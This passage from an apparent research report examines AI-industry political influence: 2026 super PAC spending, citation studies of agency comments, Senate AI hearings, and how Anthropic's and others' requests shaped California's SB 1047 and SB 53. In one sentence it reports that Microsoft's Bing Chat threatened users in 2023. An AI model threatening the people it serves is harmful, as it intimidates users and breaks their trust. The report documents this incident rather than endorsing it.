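Suppose, using hypothetical probabilities, that 40 of Leading the Future's candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other 8 each had a 50% chance. They would have won 42 seats on average (38 + 4), so a result of 41 would suggest no gain. If Public First's 17 candidates each had a 50% chance without its help, they would have won 8.5 seats on average, and 10 wins would be a gain of 1.5. That gain could easily be luck, since chance alone would typically move the total by about two seats.

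Backing a likely winner can make sense for a group that wants a grateful member of Congress, but it does not guarantee agreement on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulation that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending in House races, called for federal guardrails.

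Winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both supported AI regulation before the group backed them, so its money may have helped bring them into Congress but didn't change their position on the issue.

#### Disputed sums

Figures for Leading the Future's budget vary depending on what is counted. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the super PAC and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, while WUWM put Leading the Future's total at more than $75 million in June. FEC records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) show $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife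 gave another $25 million, bringing the total from these donors to $75 million. The larger figure may include pledges, since NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed. The Brockmans later withdrew a pledge of another $25 million.

Public First's $63 million is harder to check, because its network includes a nonprofit and three super PACs. The super PAC called Public First (2026) reported to the FEC receiving $4.91 million in the first half of 2026, $3.41 million of it in the second quarter. It spent $3.36 million that quarter, but according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, $3.3 million of this was a transfer to an affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Adding the two committees' spending together would count that money twice.

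#### The Bores race

The most expensive contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million for him. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht gives $19 million for the pro-Bores side. Days before the vote, WUWM had counted just over $15 million from both networks combined. Late spending could explain some of the difference, and other donors may account for more. A super PAC started by the crypto investor Chris Larsen, for example, had spent nearly $2 million for Bores. The Public First committee's FEC report doesn't resolve the difference, because Jobs and Democracy PAC did the spending.

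Bores lost even though, on either of the later figures, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one or more. Leading the Future's $8 million may not have caused his defeat. Leicht points out that Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start, and WUWM reported that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile.

The race may have mattered more for its effect on other politicians. Molly White, a researcher who criticizes the technology industry, told WUWM that super PACs on the winning side would use such victories to threaten other candidates. Leicht thinks big spending on both sides has already made politicians reluctant to take positions on AI. But Leading the Future lost support because of the victory. Brockman dropped his second donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't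 give again.

### How far the two camps share money

In the 2026 midterms, the side that favored AI regulation reported spending more than the side that opposed it, though much of its money came from a frontier lab. This contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO in October 2026, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

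Anthropic had given Public First Action at least $40 million by October, twice its first gift and equal to nearly two-thirds of what the whole network says it spent on the midterms. Anthropic executives and employees also supplied much of the money the Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also set up AnthroPAC, a committee that gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

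Brockman's gift links OpenAI to the other side, though OpenAI says he gave in a personal capacity. White told WUWM that the contest between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the labs, but this is only partly right, because Andreessen Horowitz gave more than Brockman did and Public First's supporters include people with no stake in Anthropic. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action said he would prefer a world without any of these PACs but was glad some of the money favored regulation.

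Lab money makes it harder to tell how much influence outsiders have on their own. Without Anthropic, Public First would have had far less to spend in 2026. A successful lab creates wealth that its founders and staff can give away, which is an argument for building frontier models separate from any direct influence the lab has on policy. Moskovitz, by contrast, made his fortune in social media and office software, so the grants to CSET didn't depend on anyone building a frontier model.

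Relying on a lab for funding also carries a risk for the recipient. Public First Action opposes federal preemption without adequate safeguards, and Amodei has called preemption "too blunt", so the group and Anthropic broadly agree for now. If Anthropic came to accept a federal law that overrode state laws, the group might have to choose between its position and a major source of funding.

Leicht expects far more money to come from employees of AI companies as stock market listings make them rich. He worries that it will go to a handful of organizations with similar tactics, which would make AI safety an easy target for opponents. He would rather see many groups that can speak to different parts of both parties. His essay takes a side in a dispute over strategy. He liked a draft federal AI law that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against, partly because the draft would have preempted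 state laws.

OpenAI has funded a group that presented itself as an outside voice. In a California state filing dated January 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose full name identifies OpenAI as a sponsor. Futurism, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that the coalition had asked child-safety nonprofits to endorse policy proposals without telling them that OpenAI was behind the coalition. The proposals closely resembled California legislation that OpenAI already supported. At least two organizations withdrew once they found out. The filing confirms the sponsorship, but the complaint about concealment rests on the organizers' accounts. Lawmakers who treated the coalition's endorsements as independent would have overestimated how many outsiders agreed with OpenAI.

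### How well resources predict outcomes

The best evidence on whether richer lobbies win predates super PACs and frontier labs. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues studied 98 federal policy issues. They drew a random sample of lobbyists from disclosure records, weighted toward the most active, and asked each about an issue they were working on. This avoided the usual bias toward famous disputes. They then identified the sides on each issue, measured their resources and followed the outcomes from 1999 to 2002.

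Resources were only weakly related to success. On most of the issues policy didn't change, so those who defended existing policy won. When policy did change, the change was often large. Baumgartner and colleagues offered two main explanations for the weak link between resources and success. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so the two sides' resources are less unequal than those of individual groups. Existing policy also already reflects earlier contests, including the advantages wealthy interests had in them, so extra spending may buy little further change.

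The first explanation fits AI well. On state preemption, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode were allied with governors and attorneys general, whose power doesn't appear in any safety group's budget. Anthropic's gifts to Public First are another example of a rich organization siding with poorer ones.

The study has limits as a guide to AI. It covered issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it can't rule out that money decides which issues get attention. It also didn't cover anything like an $8 million campaign against one House candidate. And although the correlation across the 98 issues was weak, money could still have been decisive on a few of them.

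Its finding about existing policy may matter more for AI than its finding about money. A federal AI law has to pass both houses of Congress and in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate. These requirements favor the industry when outside organizations want new federal rules. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, implied this when he told advocates of regulation that they would need a broad coalition. But on preemption, the industry is seeking the change, and the outside organizations are defending existing state laws.

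## Who comments, who testifies and whose evidence is cited

Anyone may comment on a proposed US federal regulation, including groups that can't afford a lobbyist. An agency that wants to make a binding rule normally publishes a draft, invites written comments and has to consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also ask for comments before they have a draft, through requests for information. The comments go into a public file called a docket, so researchers can count the participants and read what they sent.

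Who takes part in a consultation depends partly on how the government runs it. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and found large differences in who responded, which it attributed to outreach, consultation design and local concerns about AI. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 23.7% and nonprofits 14.3%.

### Comments to federal agencies

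The largest study of US comments on AI is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026). They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at ten agencies, choosing only dockets that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They then removed form letters and every comment shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. Individuals wrote about 80% of the short comments, so the sample describes organizations much better than it describes the public. Businesses sent 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group.

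The study used citation counts to measure which commenters give agencies the most evidence. Long comments tend to contain more citations, so it used a regression to estimate how many citations each kind of commenter would include at the same length. The regression also accounted for differences between organizations and between dockets, so ten similar comments from one organization don't count as ten independent cases. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and the estimate for each other group is that number multiplied by the group's ratio.

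| Commenter | Ratio to business | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for civil society runs from 1.83 to 2.95, so its lead over business is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance.

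The groups also favored different kinds of sources. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate, and trade groups cited legal sources at more than three times the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their trade associations may divide the work, with the associations making the legal case. If so, counting only a company's own comments would understate how much evidence its side supplied.

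These results provide little information about AI safety organizations in particular. The study defines "civil society" by industry code, so the category combines AI safety groups with nonprofits that have no interest in catastrophic risk. A university institute such as CSET would probably fall under universities, and frontier labs make up only part of the business category. The AI tool that assigned the industry codes got 84% right on a test set of 100 organizations, although the researchers kept only its more confident answers. The evidence may also come from fewer than the headline 40 dockets, because one of the study's main models lists all 2,664 comments under 26 dockets. The other 14 presumably had no comments left after filtering.

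Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own work at least once, but just 38 of them made 54.8% of all the self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions. Evidently, an organization can put its research in front of an agency without building a frontier model. However, Tran and colleagues warn that heavy self-citation by any commenter narrows the evidence an agency sees.

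### Information capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical information they submit. If AI companies were doing this through public comments, their comments would probably contain more technical evidence than other people's. Tran and colleagues found that they contained less, and concluded that comments alone offer little support for the idea that AI companies are engaged in information capture.

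That conclusion depends on citations being a good measure of information. A lab can tell an agency something new without citing anything, by describing an unpublished test of its own model, and a nonprofit can cite twenty papers that the agency already has. The study also didn't examine how commenters used their sources, which weakens its description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options open to a decision-maker. A group that cites many sources may have chosen them all to support one option, and Tran and colleagues say that civil society commenters seem to draw on whatever supports their position.

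Companies can also shape the evidence before anyone cites it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI research conference. Citing those papers raises a university's total in the citation count, even though a company produced the research. Academics may also have company ties. According to Casper and colleagues, a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had for-profit affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One of the five was a Meta vice president.

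A company can also keep evidence to itself. After its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers had nothing to cite. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can therefore prevent governments from getting that evidence, and that early rules should aim to produce it. A law that makes labs disclose test results could be more useful to outside organizations than submitting many well-referenced comments.

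### Witnesses in the Senate

Congressional committees choose their witnesses, so testifying is stronger evidence of access than sending a comment. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, for a total of 15 hours. The paper lists each witness's affiliation and labels the interest they represented. The table groups these labels.

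| Label | Witnesses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner (CSET), William Saunders |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
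| Media companies and trade groups | 3 | Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
| State government | 1 | David Scanlan (New Hampshire) |

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her full list of 21 witnesses supports a weaker claim. Eight (38%) were labeled only as industry. Adding the three who also had a second label brings the share to 52%, and adding the two with past industry ties brings it to 62%. But one of these was Bengio, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and can hardly count as a spokesman for the companies.

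Altman and Amodei were the only heads of frontier labs to testify. Amodei appeared at the second hearing with two academics, Bengio and Russell (a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley). No witness came from an AI safety advocacy group such as Encode or ControlAI. People outside the labs who worked on AI risk got access to these hearings through their standing as researchers, much as Haas's theory of expert communities would predict.

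Leach was more interested in which ideas prevailed. She sorted passages of testimony into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said at the first hearing that future tools might help cure cancer, but that current ones couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's uses without that qualification. The second belief was that nobody could stop AI's development. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies were promoting the country's values and that regulating them lightly was the American way.

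The belief that AI was unstoppable worked against some safety advocates, who wanted a pause. Russell had also signed the pause letter. At the hearing where he and Bengio testified, Senator Blumenthal, who was running it, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Russell and Bengio had access, but they seem to have had no influence on Blumenthal on this issue.

It is less certain whether the senators got these beliefs from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the AI genie back in its bottle. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive using the same image, but that executive didn't testify until the third hearing. Not all the claims came from companies, either. Russell valued the potential benefits at $14 quadrillion or more, and some outside organizations, including the CAIS Action Fund, also want to preserve American leadership in AI.

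Leach gives representative examples but no counts, so the examples don't show whether senators repeated industry's arguments more often than safety researchers' warnings. Senators did accept some of the researchers' warnings. Blumenthal, for example, thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. The hearings may have helped put that danger on the Senate's agenda, even though senators dismissed the remedy that Bengio and Russell had endorsed.

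### Expert accounts of industry influence

Much lobbying leaves no transcript, so *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, along with academics, think tank staff and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

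Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry might influence policy, could add others, and said which ones mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy, meaning direct participation in policymaking, in 13. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence policy through researchers. Nine mentioned companies managing the information that policymakers receive. Seven mentioned the deference companies get because of their status, and seven mentioned influence through the media. The mechanism closest to Wagner's idea, overloading officials with information, wasn't among the six most common answers. This fits the finding that business comments on AI contain relatively few citations.

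The experts mostly feared that industry would secure weak rules or none at all. Fewer worried about the classic form of capture, in which large companies seek strict rules, such as licensing, that keep out competitors. Most didn't think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

These counts measure attributed influence, with all the weaknesses of that method. Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that doesn't measure its share of industry's influence. Showing people a list may also have prompted answers they wouldn't otherwise have given. Many interviewees worked for organizations that compete with companies for officials' attention. The interviews also predate the large campaign donations of 2026.

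The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a more recent study, in which researchers at four universities searched news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. They could find only influence that journalists had noticed, which would leave out much of what the experts described in confidence.

### Whether comments change rules

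Records of comments and hearings show who took part, how much work they did and how they described the problem, but not what the government would have done without their input. Tran and colleagues couldn't test the effect of comments on AI, because many of the dockets haven't produced a regulation. The best evidence about effects comes from rules on other subjects.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as they made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of a bias toward business.

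This is some of the strongest evidence that outsiders are at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that building frontier models would remove that disadvantage. If companies win partly because so many of them ask for the same thing, a safety-minded lab that disagreed with the rest of the industry would lose much of that advantage and might do little better than a nonprofit.

The pattern continues after the comment period. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Companies may also get the changes they want before the public sees a draft. *Ex Parte* (2014) argues that interest groups often have important influence at that stage, both by shaping proposals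 and by keeping issues off an agency's agenda. Outside organizations that concentrate on Congress, as the Dover advocacy group did in its lobbying report, could miss both opportunities to influence rules.

Some outsiders do better. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examined a random sample of 182 rulemakings and found that community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the policy changes they wanted. But substantive changes were more likely when public interest law organizations raised environmental justice concerns, perhaps because of their legal skill or because they chose cases they could win. Allies may also help. Political scientist Maraam Dwidar, a guest on the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), found that agencies respond especially to coalitions whose members represent different kinds of people.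 Encode's alliances with conservatives, parents and actors would fit that description if they took part in rulemaking.

*When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests for changes in substance. A group that counted every accepted edit as a policy win would exaggerate its influence, because some edits only clarify wording.

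Counting how often an agency cites a group's comments would exaggerate the group's influence. Alexander Love analyzed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found, according to Tran and colleagues, that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. At most the remaining third reflect changes caused by the cited comments, because an agency may already have planned a change or made it for someone else.

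Agencies cite comments they reject partly because they have a legal duty to consider comments and respond to them. Levin (2025) describes how the Supreme Court came to treat this duty as a procedural requirement about a decade ago. An agency that ignores an important objection risks losing in court. Love found that agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which he explains as an effort to build a defensible record while keeping control of policy. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organized interests filed massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Such a comment could help overturn a rule years later, even if the agency changed nothing in response.

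Some evidence suggests that the quality of a comment matters, which is encouraging for outside experts. Former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency told researchers that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to well-made comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members. But Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations in the final rules, so Love's finding is a reason to treat this result with caution.

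Outside organizations look more influential in studies of major policy changes. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians often credit such changes to advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, even though business groups far outnumber them. Historians may give too much credit to movements with famous leaders. Still, their accounts are compatible with the rulemaking studies if, as Culpepper argues, business has the most influence when few voters are paying attention. Outside organizations would then have a better chance of getting a major AI law passed than of controlling the technical rules that implement it.

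## Case histories of state laws in California, New York and Illinois

Records of state bills show more fully than federal dockets who asked for what and who got it. California publishes successive drafts of each bill, and its committees list the bill's sponsors, supporters and opponents. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that brings a bill to a legislator or helps write and promote it. The legislator who introduces the bill is its author. Sponsors have closer access than witnesses, but the author decides which amendments to accept and the governor decides whether to sign.

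### SB 1047 and its sponsors

Before SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener outlined his AI safety plan in SB 294, a 2023 statement of intent that could not yet go through the normal legislative process. The plan would have required labs to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they would respond to any dangers. It also included strong liability for foreseeable harm and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers.

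Three nonprofits sponsored the full bill in 2024: the CAIS Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. The third had a different concern, the power of large technology companies. Its director, Teri Olle, said in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office that it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power".

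SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version of the bill would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, they would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

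Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Cloud companies had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The maximum penalty was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

The committee's amendments required independent audits from 2028, one of the most demanding duties in the bill. A sponsor may have suggested the audits, but the requirement formally came from legislators. The committee's staff denied that the bill was onerous, partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

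### What Anthropic asked for

In May, the software trade association SIIA (2024) published an industry coalition's letter opposing SB 1047. The coalition objected to requiring developers to vouch for a model's safety before training it, and thought the federal government was already dealing with the issue.

In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written but promised its support if legislators made all the changes it listed. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. The company had spent months drafting its own Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch, and it thought a state agency with no experience building frontier models would probably do worse.

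Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence, in which each company would write and publish its own safety protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly punish companies that lied about their protocol or failed to follow it. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the CAIS Action Fund, went through the changes clause by clause in Calvin, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Comparing his account with the six main requests in Anthropic's July letter gives a rough measure of preference attainment:

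- Wiener met two requests in full. He removed a rule that developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices, and made the quality of a safety protocol relevant to reasonable care.
- He met two in part. The Frontier Model Division disappeared, but its main powers went to an existing agency. Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a company before any harm occurred.
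- He left two largely unmet, the removal of identity checks on cloud customers and narrower whistleblower protections.

If a partly met request counts as half, the score is

(2 × 1 + 2 × ½ + 2 × 0) ÷ 6 = ½

Anthropic (2024) reached the same figure in a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, which called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The score gives all six requests equal weight, although they were not equally important.

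The evidence that Anthropic's request changed the bill is stronger than in most lobbying cases. The request is dated, the next draft contains much of what it asked for, and Wiener, the bill's author, credited the company. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything Anthropic wanted. Wiener had a reason to flatter a company whose support he was seeking, but little to gain from exaggerating how far it had weakened his bill.

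People who built no frontier models could also get the bill loosened, as Anthropic did. Calvin credited industry, academic and open-source developers in general, and wrote that both startups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rule. A new exemption covered anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model. The figure came from Anthropic's letter, but Calvin presented the exemption as protection for open-source developers.

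Most of the changes Anthropic requested reduced the state's power over labs, but two could have improved safety: linking safety protocols to liability and publishing the protocols. The June draft required developers to send their protocols to a state agency, while the August draft required them to publish redacted versions, so that outside researchers could check what a lab had promised.

News coverage made the concession on enforcement sound larger than it was. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. According to both Calvin's account and Anthropic's second letter, the attorney general could still act against an imminent threat.

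### The veto

OpenAI opposed the amended bill in a letter to Wiener dated August 21, the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the worst risks concerned national security. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and it quoted Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state. OpenAI didn't have to threaten to leave because a politician had already raised the possibility, which is an example of the structural power that theories of business influence describe.

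Google opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and Meta registered concerns. Meta said the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. But Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported a similar split among public figures, with the Democratic politicians Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and London Breed opposing the bill.

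The amendments did not win over the bill's opponents in Congress. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw "substantial problems". The state Senate, which had passed an earlier draft 32–1, approved the final version by a narrower 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

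Anthropic's letter to Newsom expressed cautious support at most. The company said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. It listed arguments on both sides and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, even though Newsom publicly rejected its main argument, that only the federal government should act. Other arguments may have influenced him more in private, which a veto message would not show.

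Newsom's objection to size thresholds was probably not his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The most obvious difference between the bills is that SB 53 demanded much less, which may explain why he accepted it.

### The working group and SB 53

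After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency about risks, reporting of dangerous incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation. It compared AI labs with tobacco companies, which had concealed their own evidence that smoking causes cancer.

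The working group is the clearest case in California of academics shaping a law without building a frontier model. It gave Newsom a framework he could support after rejecting Wiener's. But Newsom had chosen the group's leaders, and neither he nor the legislature had to follow its advice. Anthropic welcomed the draft report and noted that many of the recommendations matched what the company already did.

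Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had three nonprofit sponsors. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned from SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. The state doesn't set the standard frameworks must meet. SB 53 also kept CalCompute and whistleblower protections. It left out the shutdown requirement, the checks on cloud customers, the state board and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

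Legislators cut the bill further before its final votes in September. The committee's staff wrote that these cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns". The changes included:

- dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
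- letting developers report risks from internal use of their models confidentially to the state instead of publicly
- blocking local governments from regulating frontier models

The loss of the audits matters most for a law based on disclosure, because without an auditor the public has to rely largely on a company's word, or on a whistleblower, to know whether the company follows the framework it published. The working group had emphasized independent evaluation, so *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, was only partly right to present SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations.

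Trade groups kept objecting after the cuts. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, and exemptions for trade secrets. They also argued that small companies could build dangerous models. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, but Wiener kept the revenue threshold. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7, according to the California Legislature.

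OpenAI also opposed SB 53, though the committee's lists of opponents don't name it. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice or signed a testing agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 has a similar but narrower clause, which lets the state's emergency office accept a federal rule in place of parts of the law if the rule is at least as strict. OpenAI may not have prompted the clause, since other companies also wanted to avoid duplicate rules.

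#### When Anthropic endorsed the bill

Anthropic was the only frontier lab among SB 53's registered supporters. In the letter that the committee printed, Anthropic praised the recently added provision for confidential reports on internal use, so it was endorsing a version that the bill's opponents had already weakened. Its support may still have helped to pass the bill and persuade Newsom to sign it, because legislators could cite a lab that considered the requirements workable.

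Anthropic had less to lose from SB 53 than its support might suggest. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It said it still wanted a law because competition might otherwise push labs to cut back their safety work and disclosures.

SB 53 comes closer than SB 1047 did to what Anthropic had requested in July 2024. It has no Frontier Model Division, no pricing rule and no identity checks for cloud customers, and it limits penalties mostly to failures of disclosure, honesty and compliance with a company's own framework. That makes four of the six main requests. The whistleblower rules meet a fifth in part, because they exclude contractors but still protect staff who report dangers that break no rule. The score rises to

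(4 × 1 + 1 × ½ + 1 × 0) ÷ 6 = ¾

The lab's one unmet request was to link liability for a catastrophe to the quality of a company's safety protocol, and the law is weaker on that point than the lab proposed.

Anthropic may not deserve credit for the increase. The committee attributed the September cuts to the bill's opponents, who did not include Anthropic. Before those cuts, Wiener had already given developers 15 days to report incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. He may have drafted SB 53 to avoid repeating the earlier dispute.

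### Which provisions survived

The table follows the main provisions through both California bills. It uses "Wiener and sponsors" for the clauses that were in SB 1047 before the committee and Anthropic proposed changes, because the public record does not show who wrote each one.

| Provision | Proposed by | Opposed or questioned by | In SB 1047 as passed | In SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
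| Written safety protocol | Wiener and sponsors | Trade groups, over the detail required | Yes | Yes, as a published framework |
| New state regulator | Wiener and sponsors | Anthropic | Board only | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Wiener and sponsors | Anthropic, by asking for narrower enforcement | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Assembly privacy committee | Anthropic, over ambiguity; opponents of SB 53 | Yes | No |
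| Identity checks on cloud customers | Wiener and sponsors | Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Uniform prices for computing power and models | Wiener and sponsors | Anthropic and startups | No | No |
| Incident reports | Wiener and sponsors | Anthropic, over the deadline | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Wiener and sponsors | Anthropic | Narrowed | No |
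| Protocol quality as a factor in liability | Anthropic | — | Yes | No |
| CalCompute | Wiener, in 2023 | — | Yes | Yes |

The KQED headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* fairly describes the right-hand column. The sponsors kept the requirement that a lab publish a safety plan and the possible penalties for ignoring it, but the state lost most of its power to judge the plan.

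### OpenAI's subpoenas

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode. Calvin, who had moved there from the CAIS Action Fund, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the papers to his home in August. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics.

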